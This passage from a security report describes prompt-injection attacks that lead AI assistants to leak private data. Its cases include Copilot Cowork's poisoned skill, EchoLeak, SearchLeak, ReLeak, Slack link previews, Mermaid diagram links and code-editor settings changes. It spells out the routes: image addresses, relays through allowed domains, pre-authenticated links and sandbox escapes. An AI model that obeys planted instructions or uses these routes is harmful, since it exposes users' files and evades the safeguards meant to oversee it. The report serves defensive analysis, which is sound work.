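But removing one ability doesn't address the others. OpenAI's statement doesn't mention formulas that contact the network, so an auditor would still have to test them. The add-on's Google Workspace Marketplace listing also showed the same four permissions on 31 May as in April, so an administrator comparing the two listings would see no sign of the fix. The add-on may need all four for its ordinary work, but if OpenAI later gives the model another way to run code in Sheets, that code may be able to use them too. Hardy's compiler went wrong in much the same way, when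 somebody combined old code with a new permission.

OpenAI's help page for both add-ons, *ChatGPT for Excel and Google Sheets*, says that features such as VBA and macros "may not be fully supported", and it doesn't mention Apps Script. A user would probably take the phrase to mean that some macros might not work, and an administrator can't tell from it whether the assistant can run code. Android Authority had described the same limitation before PromptArmor's report, at a time when the Sheets add-on could in fact run scripts. An organisation that blocks the Sheets add-on also loses the Excel one, because the same workspace setting controls both.

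Anthropic is more definite about Claude for Excel, stating on its help page that Claude does not have macro or VBA capabilities. If that is correct, an attacker can't get Claude to write a VBA macro like the script in the ChatGPT case, however persuasive the planted text. But Anthropic lists this under "current limitations", next to data tables, so it reads as a missing feature rather than a promise to keep macros out. An audit would need to check it again after major updates.

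The statement also covers only what Claude can do, and a workbook may already contain macros. Claude accepts .xlsm files, the Excel format that can hold macros, so a company with such workbooks would need to test how its macros behave when Claude edits the cells they use. Code can also run without macros. Anthropic's list of functions that need confirmation includes some that execute code or commands, such as the older Dynamic Data Exchange.

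### What users lose without scripts

Scripts save people a lot of tedious work. ICAEW's *How to build macros in Copilot for Excel* (2026) describes an invoice report in which several people had written dates in different ways or left them out. James Wilkinson, who trains companies to use Copilot, had it write a VBA macro that put the dates into one format and filled in missing ones from elsewhere in the invoices. He also suggests a macro to standardise the headings across a 12-sheet profit and loss workbook, although Excel's Power Query could do that too.

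An assistant without scripts could still do some of this by editing cells directly. The greater loss is that it couldn't give the user a program to keep and run again on next month's report. OpenAI hasn't said which of the add-on's legitimate uses depended on generating Apps Script, so outsiders can't judge how much its customers lost.

Developers can keep much of the benefit by letting the assistant write a script but having a person run it. For example, Microsoft's *Introduction to Office Scripts in Excel* describes a preview feature in which AI drafts a starter script for the user to review and modify. Users start a script by selecting the Run button.

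This protects users only if they can understand the code. Many people ask an assistant for a script because they can't write one themselves, and they may click "Run" as readily as people once clicked "Enable Content". ICAEW tells accountants to check Copilot's code for errors. If a macro fails, Wilkinson suggests uploading the script and the workbook to ChatGPT or Claude for a second opinion. The second model may well find out why the macro failed, but a macro can steal data without failing. Uploading the workbook also gives another company a copy of the figures.

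Microsoft lets Copilot in Excel run code itself. Microsoft's *Early preview of Agent Mode in Excel is available* describes Agent Mode as carrying out its plan by "writing and executing code". Agent Mode has since become the ordinary way of editing with Copilot, and Microsoft's *What is New in Excel for April 2026* (2026) announced that users could also work with Python directly from Copilot. PromptArmor warns that planted instructions could make AI-generated Python gather data from across a workbook for theft. Sending the data out would still require a route such as a network formula.

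Copilot's users can add "skills", which may contain scripts. Microsoft's *What is Copilot in Excel?* says that skills give Copilot no new way to run code and that code runs through its existing tools in "approved environments". The page doesn't explain what makes an environment approved or what it can access, and it doesn't mention VBA. Administrators concerned about this can't turn off Copilot in Excel by itself, because it comes under the settings for Copilot Chat.

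Whether Google's assistant can write or run scripts is less clear. PromptArmor's guide describes Gemini in Sheets as generating table templates, analysing data and suggesting formulas. That description doesn't mention scripts, but it only summarises the product's main uses, so the omission doesn't show that Gemini can't write or run them.

Microsoft says it learned from building Office Agent, a separate assistant that works through Copilot's chat, that general-purpose code execution is sometimes preferable to tools made for one task. A developer who removes code execution from such a system may have to replace it with many narrow tools, each of which would need its own audit.

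Isolating code is a compromise between removing it and trusting it. No Longer Set's *Will OfficeScripts Replace VBA?* quotes a reply in which the Excel team says it runs add-ins' JavaScript in a sandbox with few privileges. Office Scripts follow a similar principle. If the script in the ChatGPT case had run under their rules, it might still have sent out the financial model if it could reach a suitable web service. But it would not have had the user's sign-in tokens, so it could not have used them to collect the other workbooks.

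## Link previews and messages that load images

An assistant that can't write formulas or run scripts may still be able to send messages, and chat and mail programs act on what messages contain. For example, when someone posts a web address in the workplace chat app Slack, a card appears beneath it with the page's title, a short description and often a picture. This link preview lets readers see where a link leads without opening it. Developers call the process "unfurling".

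Slack's developer guide *Unfurling links in messages* describes how Slack builds the card. When a message contains a full web address, Slack's servers request it to find out whether it leads to text or to an image, video or audio file. If it leads to an ordinary web page, the servers look for the title, description and picture that many sites supply for link previews. Slack then attaches the card to the message. By default, it does this for links posted by apps as well as by people.

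PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* points out that a preview makes the same type of network request as a click. This was mostly harmless when people wrote the messages. Someone who shares a news article has usually copied the address from the news site, so the preview gives the site little new information. But planted instructions can make an assistant put private data into a link's address, as Claude did with the image formula, and Slack's servers then send that data to the attacker's site when they generate the preview.

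Without link previews, the user would have to click the link for the data to leave. Companies train their staff not to click on strange links, but with previews on, the data may have left before the user has read the message.

### Warnings from 2024 to 2026

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, described this risk in an August 2024 post, *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*. If a Slack chatbot can also read websites, instructions on a website could make it post a link containing parts of the earlier conversation. Slack would then send those parts to the attacker when it fetched the link to build a preview. To demonstrate the request, Rehberger posted a harmless test link through a Slack app and found a visit from Slack's link-expanding bot in the web server's log.

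In *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, Willison (2024) called this a vulnerability he "hadn't thought about before", although he had followed prompt injection closely. He noted that the chat app Discord also fetches links to build previews.

Rehberger later found the same weakness in a connector that Anthropic had published as a reference example for linking AI models to Slack. Anthropic had stopped maintaining the connector by the time of Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory*, so Rehberger advised remaining users to assess the risk and patch it themselves. NIST's *CVE-2025-34072 Detail* lists the flaw as a vulnerability in Anthropic's connector, although the entry traces the leak to Slack's automatic previews.

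In February 2026, PromptArmor still called the risk "largely unrecognized". Its main example was OpenClaw, an AI agent that people use through messaging apps. With the default settings for Telegram, OpenClaw's messages produced previews that could leak data. The method was essentially the one Rehberger had described 18 months earlier, but by then many more people were using agents through chat apps. PromptArmor set up a public test page so that users could check other pairings of agents and apps.

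### Who can switch previews off

Slack gives the most effective control to whoever posts the message. An app can turn off previews for each message with two options, one for text pages and one for media. If the app sets both to "false", Slack doesn't visit the link. Setting only one to "false" probably isn't enough, because Slack has to fetch the link to find out which kind of content it contains.

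Disabling previews with these options has little effect on users, because the options apply only to messages that the app posts. People's own links keep their previews, whereas disabling linked data types in Excel removes everyone's web pictures. Slack now recommends that developers consider disabling previews for messages from a language model, but it has left them on by default, so each developer has to know about the problem. The developer should also set the options in fixed code, because if the model could choose them, planted instructions could influence the choice.

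OpenClaw has a similar switch in its configuration file for Telegram. Users who changed it and repeated PromptArmor's test would see that the test page no longer received their data. PromptArmor also wants chat apps to offer preview settings for individual chats and channels. A company could then turn previews off wherever assistants post, without relying on the maker of each assistant.

Readers have less control. Slack's *Share links and set preview preferences* explains how a user can remove a preview or hide all previews, but Slack has already contacted the site by the time a preview appears. Hiding previews probably doesn't prevent the request either, since the preference concerns what one reader sees and the request comes from Slack's servers. Slack also doesn't expand links in a message that contains more than five, but it's unclear from the help page whether its servers still request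 them. An auditor therefore can't treat a missing preview as evidence that no request took place.

Slack's servers make the request, so controls on the user's device or network don't stop it. The user's computer never contacts the attacker's site, and a company firewall or monitoring software on a laptop detects only ordinary traffic to Slack. Action1's advice for the Excel flaw, to restrict and monitor outbound traffic from Office programs, would have no effect here.

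Controls on the assistant's own browsing can also miss link preview requests, because the assistant only writes the address and the chat app fetches it. OpenAI, for instance, describes safeguards that aim to stop an agent from leaking a user's data through a web address it fetches. Those safeguards can't catch a leak through a link preview unless the assistant's maker also checks the addresses in outgoing messages.

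Microsoft Teams administrators can turn automatic link previews on or off for their users, according to Microsoft's *Create and manage messaging policies*. Messages can also contain images stored on outside servers, but Microsoft's description of the setting doesn't mention these images.

### Why mail programs hold images back

Mail programs have dealt with external images for much longer. *Automatically download pictures from the Internet in Outlook for Mac* explains that the program doesn't load them by default because loading them can tell the sender that the address is active and that the message arrived. Microsoft regards this as a privacy matter, and its help page for Outlook on phones, *What is Block External Images in my settings?*, states that "External images are not a security threat" and offers blocking as an additional privacy protection.

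That is reasonable for an ordinary web beacon, whose sender chooses the address in advance, but not for images whose addresses an assistant writes after reading the user's files.

Outlook's controls also depend on who sent the message. According to Microsoft's *RM565862* (2026), an entry in its product roadmap, Outlook on the web and the new Outlook for Windows load outside content by default only for safe senders. This works well against spam, but when an assistant emails the user from the user's own account, the user is the sender. It is unclear from the roadmap entry whether users count as safe senders to themselves. Excel has a similar weakness because Office assumes that files people create themselves are safe.

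Blocking can also be incomplete. On phones, it applies only while the user is reading a message, so someone who has turned outside images off could still load them by writing a reply.

As another protection, the new Outlook for Windows loads images through Microsoft's own service. Office Watch's *New Outlook's blocked images problem* criticises this as a way for Microsoft to snoop on its customers, while Microsoft presents it as protection against malicious content. Neither argument concerns private data in the image's address. Microsoft's service still has to request the image from the outside server, so any such data would go with the request, as with Slack's previews.

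### The Copilot Cowork case

Copilot Cowork is a Microsoft 365 assistant that carries out tasks across several programs, such as gathering documents, writing a report and emailing it. It works with its user's permissions, so it can read nearly anything the user can. It was still in preview in May 2026, when PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed how an attacker could steal files by planting instructions for it to follow.

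Microsoft had told users in April that Cowork asks permission before sensitive actions, such as sending an email or posting in Teams. PromptArmor found that Cowork sent messages without asking when the user was the only recipient, and that users had no setting to change this. Even a message to oneself can disclose information to others, because loading outside images contacts the servers that hold them. The obvious rationale for the exception, that a message to oneself can't embarrass anyone or reach the wrong person, doesn't account for this.

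In the demonstration, the user uploaded a skill they had found online. A skill is a file of instructions that tells Cowork how to do a particular job. The researchers had planted their own instructions in five of the file's 81 lines, and those five were about as long as the lines around them. When the user asked Cowork to review the week's work, it used the skill, collected recent files containing financial and personal data, and posted a recap to the user in Teams. The recap contained images with addresses on the researchers' server, and Teams requested those images when the user opened it.

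These addresses contained **pre-authenticated download links**, which let anyone who opens them download the file without signing in. Cowork can obtain such links for the user's files in OneDrive and SharePoint, Microsoft's services for storing and sharing documents. In the Excel attack, Claude had to fit a summary of the figures into the image's address, but here a short link was enough to expose an entire document. PromptArmor doesn't say how long the links remain valid, so it is unclear how quickly an attacker would have to use them.

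A pre-authenticated link resembles the ticket that Hardy proposed for the compiler. But the link works for anyone who has it, so it is dangerous to give one to an assistant that a stranger can persuade to pass it on.

The user had little chance of noticing. No approval prompt appeared. Cowork listed its actions after the task, but PromptArmor couldn't see what the Teams message said there, even by clicking on the action. The user could first see the message in Teams, and opening it there completed the theft.

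The attack worked in all five of PromptArmor's trials, and it didn't depend on how the user worded the request, provided that Cowork used the skill. Five trials are enough to show that the result was not a rare accident, but too few to estimate the success rate precisely. An attack that works only 55 per cent of the time would still succeed in all five trials about one time in 20.

PromptArmor first let Cowork choose automatically between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the more advanced Claude Opus 4.7. When it then selected Opus 4.7 directly, the same planted text worked again. Opus 4.7 searched more thoroughly and leaked more, including every document from the user's earlier Cowork sessions that week. The newer model had been harder to fool in PromptArmor's Excel tests. A more capable model may therefore resist more attacks and still do more damage when one succeeds.

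### Scheduled tasks

Cowork can also run a request on a schedule. Microsoft's examples include a daily briefing sent to the user at 9 a.m. and a status report every Friday. Such tasks help explain why Microsoft might not want an approval prompt for messages users send to themselves, since a briefing is much less useful if the user has to approve it each morning.

A scheduled task lets the attack work without a new request from the user. Cowork looks for custom skills in a OneDrive folder at the start of each conversation, so a poisoned skill stays available until someone deletes it. If a scheduled weekly recap used that skill, Cowork could prepare a new message with links to that week's files while the user was away. The user would only have to open the message, as people do with a report they have asked for.

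Approvals give limited protection when tasks run unattended, because the user may approve messages before Cowork has written them. Microsoft's *Get started with Cowork*, updated in August 2026, explains that Copilot may ask for the necessary approvals when the user sets up a recurring task, so that the task can run unattended later.

### Harmless features in combination

PromptArmor describes Cowork's intended capabilities as benign "in isolation". People want reminders and briefings without extra clicks, they expect pictures in their messages to appear, and a download link saves a colleague from having to sign in. A reviewer could reasonably approve any one of these features on its own. The danger came from combining them in an assistant that could read private files, get links to them and write a message that Teams would display with outside images.

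PromptArmor therefore treated the problem as a risk in the system's design instead of a specific bug. Microsoft could break the chain by requiring approval for messages to oneself, stopping Teams and Outlook from loading outside images in messages that Cowork writes, or preventing Cowork from obtaining pre-authenticated links. Blocking images only in Cowork's messages would probably disrupt users least, for the same reason as turning off Slack's previews only for an assistant's messages.

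Microsoft's *Application card*, which describes Cowork and its safeguards, reports tests of whether someone could manipulate Cowork into emailing unintended recipients, acting without proper approval or exceeding the user's permissions. These tests might not have detected PromptArmor's attack, because the message went to the user, Cowork's rules required no approval for it, and the user had access to every file. A test for this attack would also have to check what Teams does when it displays the message.

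### The SharePoint restriction and its cost

PromptArmor mainly advises reducing what each user can access, since Cowork can reach the same material. It also suggests a SharePoint policy that blocks downloads. Administrators can apply it to a whole site or to files with a particular sensitivity label. According to PromptArmor's *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* (2026), Copilot can still use these files' content in its answers but can't obtain a download link.

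The policy affects people as well as the assistant. Users can open the files only in a browser, not in apps such as Word and Excel, and can't download, print or sync them. A finance team that relies on desktop Excel would have to change how it works with every protected workbook, even for tasks that don't involve Cowork.

The restriction also leaves Copilot able to read protected files, so an attacker who can't get a download link might instead extract figures from a file through an image address, as in the Excel attack. Administrators can prevent this by excluding a sensitive site from Copilot entirely, but then Copilot can't help anyone with the documents there.

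Other advice in the guide would not have stopped this attack. It recommends forbidding users to choose "Don't ask again" when Cowork requests approval, which is sensible for messages to other people but has no effect on messages that never trigger a request. Reviewing custom skills before use is more relevant. However, Cowork loads them automatically from each user's OneDrive, so administrators have limited oversight, and Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork common questions* confirms that Microsoft doesn't validate them. PromptArmor adds that the planted text could also arrive by other routes, such as web content, so reviewing skills would not be enough.

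### What Microsoft has changed since

Microsoft's documentation from June 2026, the month after PromptArmor's report, still described approval in the same general terms. The application card called approval Cowork's "primary safety mechanism" and did not mention an exception for messages to oneself. By August, Microsoft's introductory guide described approval more narrowly, as applying to "actions involving other people, such as sending emails or messages". This fits the behaviour PromptArmor found, because a message to oneself involves nobody else, but the guide doesn't mention the exception either. By then, Cowork had moved from preview to general availability for work accounts.

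A different flaw in Cowork let code get around the sandbox's limits on network access. PromptArmor reported it on 24 June, and Microsoft confirmed on 19 August that it had mitigated the problem, according to PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox*. That fix doesn't cover the message attack, in which Teams or Outlook contacts the external server from outside the sandbox.

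Microsoft also planned new image settings for Outlook on the web and the new Outlook for Windows, for release in July 2026. They let customers block all outside images, including those from safe senders, which should close the Outlook route for anyone who turns the block on. The default stays the same, and the roadmap entry doesn't cover Teams, where PromptArmor ran its demonstration. None of these documents announces a change to messages that Cowork sends to its own user, so an administrator would have to test whether they still go out without approval and whether Teams still loads their images.

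## Images and diagrams in the assistant's answers

In the Copilot Cowork attack, Teams loaded images from a message that the assistant had sent to its own user. An assistant can cause the same kind of leak without sending a message. When it answers a question in a chat window, the host turns the answer into a web page, which can also load images.

A language model produces only text, so the host must convert the text to show headings, tables or links. Developers call this step **rendering**. Many assistants write in Markdown, a notation that uses punctuation for formatting. Two asterisks on each side of a word make it bold, and a caption with a web address beside it can become a link or a picture. The host translates the Markdown into HTML, the language of web pages, which the user's browser displays. Some hosts also include Mermaid, a tool that turns a short written description into a flowchart.

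If the page contains an image, the browser requests it from whatever address the model wrote. The model can therefore cause an outbound request just by replying to the user, without using any tool that a developer would think to declare.

An attacker can use this to send out private data in the image's address, as in the Excel attack. The model can also put the data in an ordinary link, as Microsoft (2025) notes in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*, but then the data isn't sent until the user clicks the link.

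A host can try to remove outside links and images from the model's text before displaying it. It can also restrict where the browser may load images from, in case the removal misses something.

### Content security policy and relays

A **content security policy** is a set of rules that a website sends to the browser along with a page, including a list of the sites from which the page may load images. If the page contains an image from any other site, the browser doesn't request it. Ordinary code enforces the policy, so text that an attacker plants to mislead the model can't override it.

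However, the browser checks only the server it contacts directly. If the policy allows a service that fetches any web address it is given, that service can act as a **relay**. The browser sends its request to the allowed service, which then contacts the attacker's server with the private data still in the address. A service that stores what visitors send it can also act as a relay if an attacker can open an account there and read the stored data.

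Google's chatbot Bard had this problem in 2023, soon after Google gave it access to users' personal documents. Instructions in a shared Google Doc could make Bard put data from earlier in the chat into an image's address. Willison, in *Hacking Google Bard*, explained that Google's policy allowed images only from its own domain, but that part of that domain also runs programs that customers write in Apps Script. An attacker could write one to collect the data. Google said it had fixed the reported problem, but Willison wondered how well the fix would hold up against variations of the attack.

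In January 2026, Willison noted a flaw in the mail program Superhuman. The program's policy allowed requests to a Google address that also serves Google Forms. An image request could therefore submit a form entry containing text from private emails, which the form's owner could then read.

In both cases the browser followed its rules. The policy allowed a company's domain, so the policy's safety depended on every service the company ran there.

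### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot searches a user's email, files and Teams chats for material relevant to a question, and adds what it finds to the model's input. Outsiders who can't use a company's Copilot can still email its employees. More than 10,000 businesses had built Copilot into their work by mid-2024, according to *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study of the flaw of that name.

Aim Labs, the research team of Aim Security, found EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) by sending an email with planted instructions. The attack worked when the victim asked Copilot a question to which the email seemed relevant, even if they had never opened it. Copilot then read the email together with the victim's private material, picked out the most sensitive item and put it into an image's address.

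Microsoft had three defences against this, and the researchers got past them all. A classifier, a model trained to sort texts into categories, failed to flag the email as an attack. Copilot also removed outside links and images from its answers, but the filter missed some of the ways to write them in Markdown.

The last obstacle was the content security policy, which limited the sites from which Copilot's page could load images. Aim Labs published the list of allowed sites. It had 29 different entries, and 11 of them covered every address under a domain. The SharePoint entry covered the sites of all Microsoft's customers, including any that an attacker might set up. The researchers found a relay in SharePoint, but it worked only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. They then found one in Teams without this requirement.

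Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. When Aim disclosed it on 11 June, Fortune (2025) called it the first known zero-click attack on an AI agent. Its severity score was 9.3 out of 10. In a statement that the AI Incident Database reproduces, Microsoft said that it had updated its products, that customers didn't need to do anything, and that it was adding "defense-in-depth measures". Microsoft didn't say in the statement whether it had repaired the filter, closed the relay in Teams or shortened the list.

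Aim Labs knew of no setting that a customer's administrator could have used to prevent the attack. With Excel's image formulas, by contrast, administrators can at least disable linked data types.

### The Mermaid diagram flaw

In July 2025, Microsoft wrote that it had blocked several ways of getting data out of its assistants, including generating "certain untrusted links". On 15 August, the researcher Adam Logue reported that Copilot could still put such a link inside a diagram.

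Cyber Security News' *Copilot Prompt Injection Vulnerability* describes an attack that began when a user asked Copilot to summarise an Excel workbook containing instructions in white text, spread over several sheets. Copilot instead used its email search tool to collect recent messages. It then drew a Mermaid diagram that looked like a login button, with the encoded messages in the button's link. A user who clicked it, thinking they had to sign in to see the document, would send the emails to Logue's server.

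Searching email was a declared tool, but the button came from features that Mermaid offers for ordinary flowcharts, where an author may want coloured boxes that link to other pages. The list of permitted image sources couldn't have stopped this attack, because it controls what the page loads by itself, not where a click takes the user.

Mermaid had also leaked data in an earlier attack on the code editor Cursor, where a diagram loaded an outside image without a click. Logue noted the similarity. Anyone checking Copilot's features against flaws already reported in other products would have had a reason to test its diagrams.

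Microsoft confirmed the flaw on 8 September and fixed it by 26 September, but paid Logue no bounty because Copilot was outside its reward programme. The fix removed working links from the diagrams that Copilot draws. According to daily.dev's summary of Logue's post, users can no longer interact with any dynamic content in the diagrams. Users lose little, since most people only want to look at a flowchart.

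### SearchLeak

SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) started with a link instead of a document. Like many search pages, Copilot's search page for businesses let a web address include a query, so that someone could share a search with a colleague. But Copilot treated the query as instructions. An attacker could write instructions into a link to a genuine Microsoft address, and the victim only had to click it. In *SearchLeak*, Taler (2026) showed how Copilot would then search the victim's mailbox and put an email's subject line into an image's address. Subject lines sometimes contain one-time security codes, which an attacker could use to get into other accounts.

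To guard against images of this kind, Copilot displayed any HTML in an answer as plain text, so the browser would show the code for an image instead of loading it. But Copilot did this only when the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer as the model wrote it, and had already requested the image by then. Someone who inspected only the finished answer would have concluded that the safeguard worked.

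The content security policy allowed images from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing can find pictures similar to one the user supplies, and to do this its servers fetch the supplied picture from its address. Bing therefore passed the data on to the attacker. Bing had been on the list that Aim Labs published a year earlier.

According to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*, Microsoft fixed SearchLeak on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and said it had seen no evidence of malicious use. Microsoft rated the flaw critical on its own scale, but the numerical severity score was only 6.5, partly because the victim had to click. The need for a click may not reduce the risk much, because staff who check links before clicking and software that blocks suspicious links would both have found Microsoft's own domain.

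Taler works for the data security company Varonis, which advises developers to clean up an answer when displaying it. It also recommends reviewing every domain in a content security policy for services that fetch addresses supplied by users. This review is useful to auditors because they can look for such relays in the list without knowing how an attacker might fool the model.

### ReLeak

By December 2026, Aim Labs had become Cato AI Labs, after the security company Cato Networks bought Aim Security. On 3 December the team published ReLeak, the report by Simonovich on three more ways to take data from Microsoft 365 Copilot. Each began as EchoLeak had, with an email that the victim never needed to open and an ordinary question that led Copilot to read it. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, matches each route with its fix:

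| Feature | How the data left | CVE | Fixed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images in answers | The browser loaded an image through Bing, which contacted the attacker's server | CVE-2026-124115 | 15 November |
| Files that Copilot creates | Microsoft's background processing followed a link inside the file | CVE-2026-124132 | 11 November |
| Code interpreter | Code that Copilot ran contacted the attacker's server directly | CVE-2026-78501 | 17 September |

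Antipov (2026) points out in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* that the image route was similar to SearchLeak's but needed no click. Cato reported its findings to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August, several weeks after SearchLeak was disclosed, so Microsoft's fix for SearchLeak had not stopped Copilot's answers from using Bing as a relay. The fix may have dealt with the link that carried the instructions, or with the late clean-up, but not with Bing's part in the attack.

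In the second route, Copilot saved a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file to OneDrive or SharePoint containing a link with private data in its address. Microsoft's servers process stored files in the background, and they followed the link while doing so. In Cato's tests, the requests arrived one to eight minutes after the chat ended, even though nobody had opened the file, according to Pixel Magazine's *Três ataques zero-click ao Microsoft 365 Copilot já foram corrigidos* (2026).

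This is a clear example of an inherited capability. Copilot had permission to create a document, and the storage service carried out the remaining steps of the leak. A tester who watched the network only during the conversation would have missed the leak. As with Slack's previews, monitoring the user's computer wouldn't have revealed it either.

The code interpreter is different because Microsoft deliberately gave Copilot the ability to run code. The interpreter runs Python in a sandbox. Microsoft's documentation states that no network traffic can enter or leave the sandbox, but the researchers got data out. The flaw's severity score was raised from 7.4 to 8.6. An auditor who relied on the documentation would have recorded that the interpreter could not send data out. Agents that customers build with Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio can also use the interpreter, but Antipov writes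 that nobody has confirmed that the flaws affect them.

Microsoft made all three fixes on its own servers. Cato said it knew of no affected customers and no real attacks. Its researchers had used AI agents to search for weaknesses. Under human direction, the agents wrote test cases, studied Copilot's refusals and adjusted their next attempts. If attackers work the same way, they will find new routes faster than they used to.

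### A fault in the design or a series of bugs?

Cato concludes that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. It argues that Copilot still couldn't reliably tell untrusted content from legitimate instructions, and that Microsoft's filters for planted instructions stopped none of the three attacks. Cato sells protection for AI systems, and the original EchoLeak article ended by recommending Aim's product, so Cato benefits if customers think Microsoft's defences are inadequate. Still, the attacks worked, and Microsoft fixed the flaws they used.

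Microsoft calls indirect prompt injection "an inherent risk" of the way language models work. It divides its defences into probabilistic ones, such as the classifier, which make an attack less likely to succeed, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail whatever the model does. Since nobody knows how to detect planted instructions with certainty, Microsoft says it designs its systems so that a successful injection doesn't harm the customer.

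After Johann Rehberger reported that an assistant could leak data through Markdown images, Microsoft blocked the route deterministically. Microsoft says it also looks for variants of any flaw that researchers report, and that it took similar steps against untrusted links. Rehberger's 2024 post on Embrace The Red, *Microsoft Copilot*, had shown Copilot displaying links to an attacker's site after reading a malicious email.

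The filters' failure in ReLeak is unsurprising because Microsoft expects some injections to get through. It is harder to explain why the data could still leave.

Part of the explanation is that software has bugs, and popular software attracts people who look for them. Researchers find mistakes like the timing error in SearchLeak and the gap in the code interpreter's isolation in many products without AI. Taler describes the Bing weakness as a type of flaw that has existed for more than a decade. Copilot also does more than it did in 2025, and each new feature brings new errors. The links in Mermaid diagrams fit this explanation well, since Microsoft removed them in under two months and none of the later attacks used them.

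The four disclosures described here are not the only ones. In August 2026, for instance, Varonis revealed another flaw, CoSnitch, which Microsoft also fixed on its servers, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. The number of disclosures can't show whether a product is badly designed, because a long list could mean only that several skilled teams are testing it.

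Bing's repeated role in these attacks is better evidence of a design fault. It was on the published list in June 2025, it passed on stolen data in SearchLeak, and it did so again in ReLeak after Microsoft had fixed SearchLeak. As long as Copilot's page loads images from addresses that the model writes, Copilot is safe only if none of the permitted sites can act as a relay. Engineers at Bing or Teams have good reasons to build services that fetch web addresses, and they may not know that these services undermine Copilot's protection.

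EchoLeak relied partly on a weakness in language models themselves. An email from outside the organisation directed the model to private data inside it. Aim Labs called this an "LLM scope violation", though Willison (2025) saw no need for a new term for such a familiar problem. Every company that builds an assistant faces it, so blaming Microsoft alone would be unfair, but Microsoft does decide what its software does with the text the model produces.

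Copilot could, for example, show pictures in its answers only when ordinary code had supplied the address, such as the address of a chart it had just drawn. The model could then choose among pictures but couldn't write private data into an address. This restriction would probably have blocked the image routes in EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak, whatever the policy allowed, but it would not have addressed the saved files or the code interpreter. Users would also lose some pictures from the web.

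Microsoft relies on the user's consent for some actions. For example, Copilot can draft an email, but the user has to send it. Consent is less practical for loading images, because a page may load dozens of them and a user who had to approve each one would soon stop reading the requests.

Both companies compare the problem to memory errors in older software, where a program writes more data than fits in the space set aside for it and an attacker uses the overflow to take control. Engineers never found all these errors, but they added general protections, including the "stack canary", a value in memory that the program checks for signs of overwriting. A canary can stop an attack that uses an undiscovered error. Blocking a reported route and its variants does not protect against a different kind of route, such as the background processing of files.

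The nearest equivalent for assistants may be information-flow control, where the system records where each piece of data came from and restricts what it can influence. The system could then block an answer that drew on an outsider's email from loading any outside image, and could save a file based on it without working links. Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* recommends the method to other developers, and in 2025 Microsoft described its own system of this type, FIDES, as research towards its next generation of defences. Neither document states that Copilot uses it.

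The guidance warns that these layered defences add complexity, can slow a system down, and need adapting to each product. Copilot would be a difficult case because its users want it to combine outside email with internal files. A user who asks it to answer a supplier's question about an order needs a reply based on both, and a strict rule would not distinguish that reply from an attack.

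## Settings and project files in code editors

Text files control much of a code editor's behavior, and an embedded assistant spends much of its time editing text files. An ordinary declared tool for editing files is therefore unusually powerful, because it may also be able to change how the editor behaves.

A programming project is a folder that contains the program's source code and files that tell the editor how to handle that code. In Microsoft's editor, Visual Studio Code (VS Code), a project can include its own settings, commands for building and testing the program, and a list of outside tools for the assistant. Programmers store these files with the code so that everyone who downloads the project gets the same set-up. VS Code's *Workspace Trust* help page warns that people who download a project may unknowingly run a malicious command in it.

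An assistant with permission to edit files can therefore also change what the editor does. VS Code reloads some settings files after each change, so a new setting can take effect without a restart. Unlike a macro, which at least looks like a program, a dangerous change to a settings file may be a single line among dozens and is easy to overlook.

### The IDEsaster study

An integrated development environment, or IDE, is a code editor with built-in tools for running and testing code. In December 2025, Ari Marzouk published a study of AI-assisted editors under the name IDEsaster. Marzouk tested more than 10 products over six months and found all of them vulnerable, with more than 30 flaws in total. Of these, 24 have CVE numbers.

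The products shared weaknesses because few of their makers had written an editor from scratch. Cursor and Amazon's Kiro are built from VS Code's published source code, and GitHub Copilot runs inside VS Code. An attack that uses a VS Code feature may therefore work through any assistant in these editors, whatever tools the assistant's maker has declared. Marzouk mainly criticized the makers for leaving this shared layer out of their threat models, the lists of dangers they plan for.

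The shared layer also affects how to read the totals, because one editor feature can expose five assistants and be counted as five flaws. For the same reason, a perfect score is less surprising across related products than across unrelated ones.

Some of the findings used known techniques, such as changing the assistant's own configuration. Aim Labs had found a flaw of this kind in Cursor and named it CurXecute. SecurityWeek reported that planted instructions could make the assistant add an entry to its list of tool servers, the programs that supply it with extra tools, and that Cursor ran the new entry before the user had accepted the edit. Another known technique was to use commands that the assistant could run without asking. AWS's security bulletin *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), which Marzouk lists among the responses to the study, describes such a problem with simple file-search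 commands. Embrace The Red had already written about this problem.

Those attacks use powers that the makers had deliberately given their assistants. Marzouk's three case studies use features of the editor underneath.

### A data file that contacts a server

The first case involves JSON, a text format that programs use for data and settings. A JSON file can name a **schema**, which describes the entries the file should contain. The editor uses the schema to suggest entries and point out mistakes. If the schema is on the web, the editor fetches it.

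When an editor fetches a schema from an address in a file, an assistant can leak private information by putting it in that address, much as it can with Excel's IMAGE formula. The file may be one that nobody would think to protect.

Marzouk also found that the request could go out while the editor was still previewing the change, so a user who noticed the strange address and rejected the edit would have been too late. SearchLeak had a similar timing problem.

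### A setting that names a program

The second case can do more damage because some settings tell the editor where to find a program, such as a linter, which checks code for likely mistakes. If an assistant changes the setting to a different program, the editor runs that program instead of the linter. An attacker who controls the program can then do much of what the user can do on the computer.

Microsoft knew about the danger before assistants could edit files. VS Code already ignored such settings in projects the user didn't trust, because a stranger might have written them. But an assistant can write the same settings in a project the user does trust.

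Most editor users would consider running a linter part of the editor's job, and the user may have turned the linter on years ago. The attack only requires changing which program the editor runs, so an assistant without a command-line tool could still cause a command to run.

### The same settings in a second file

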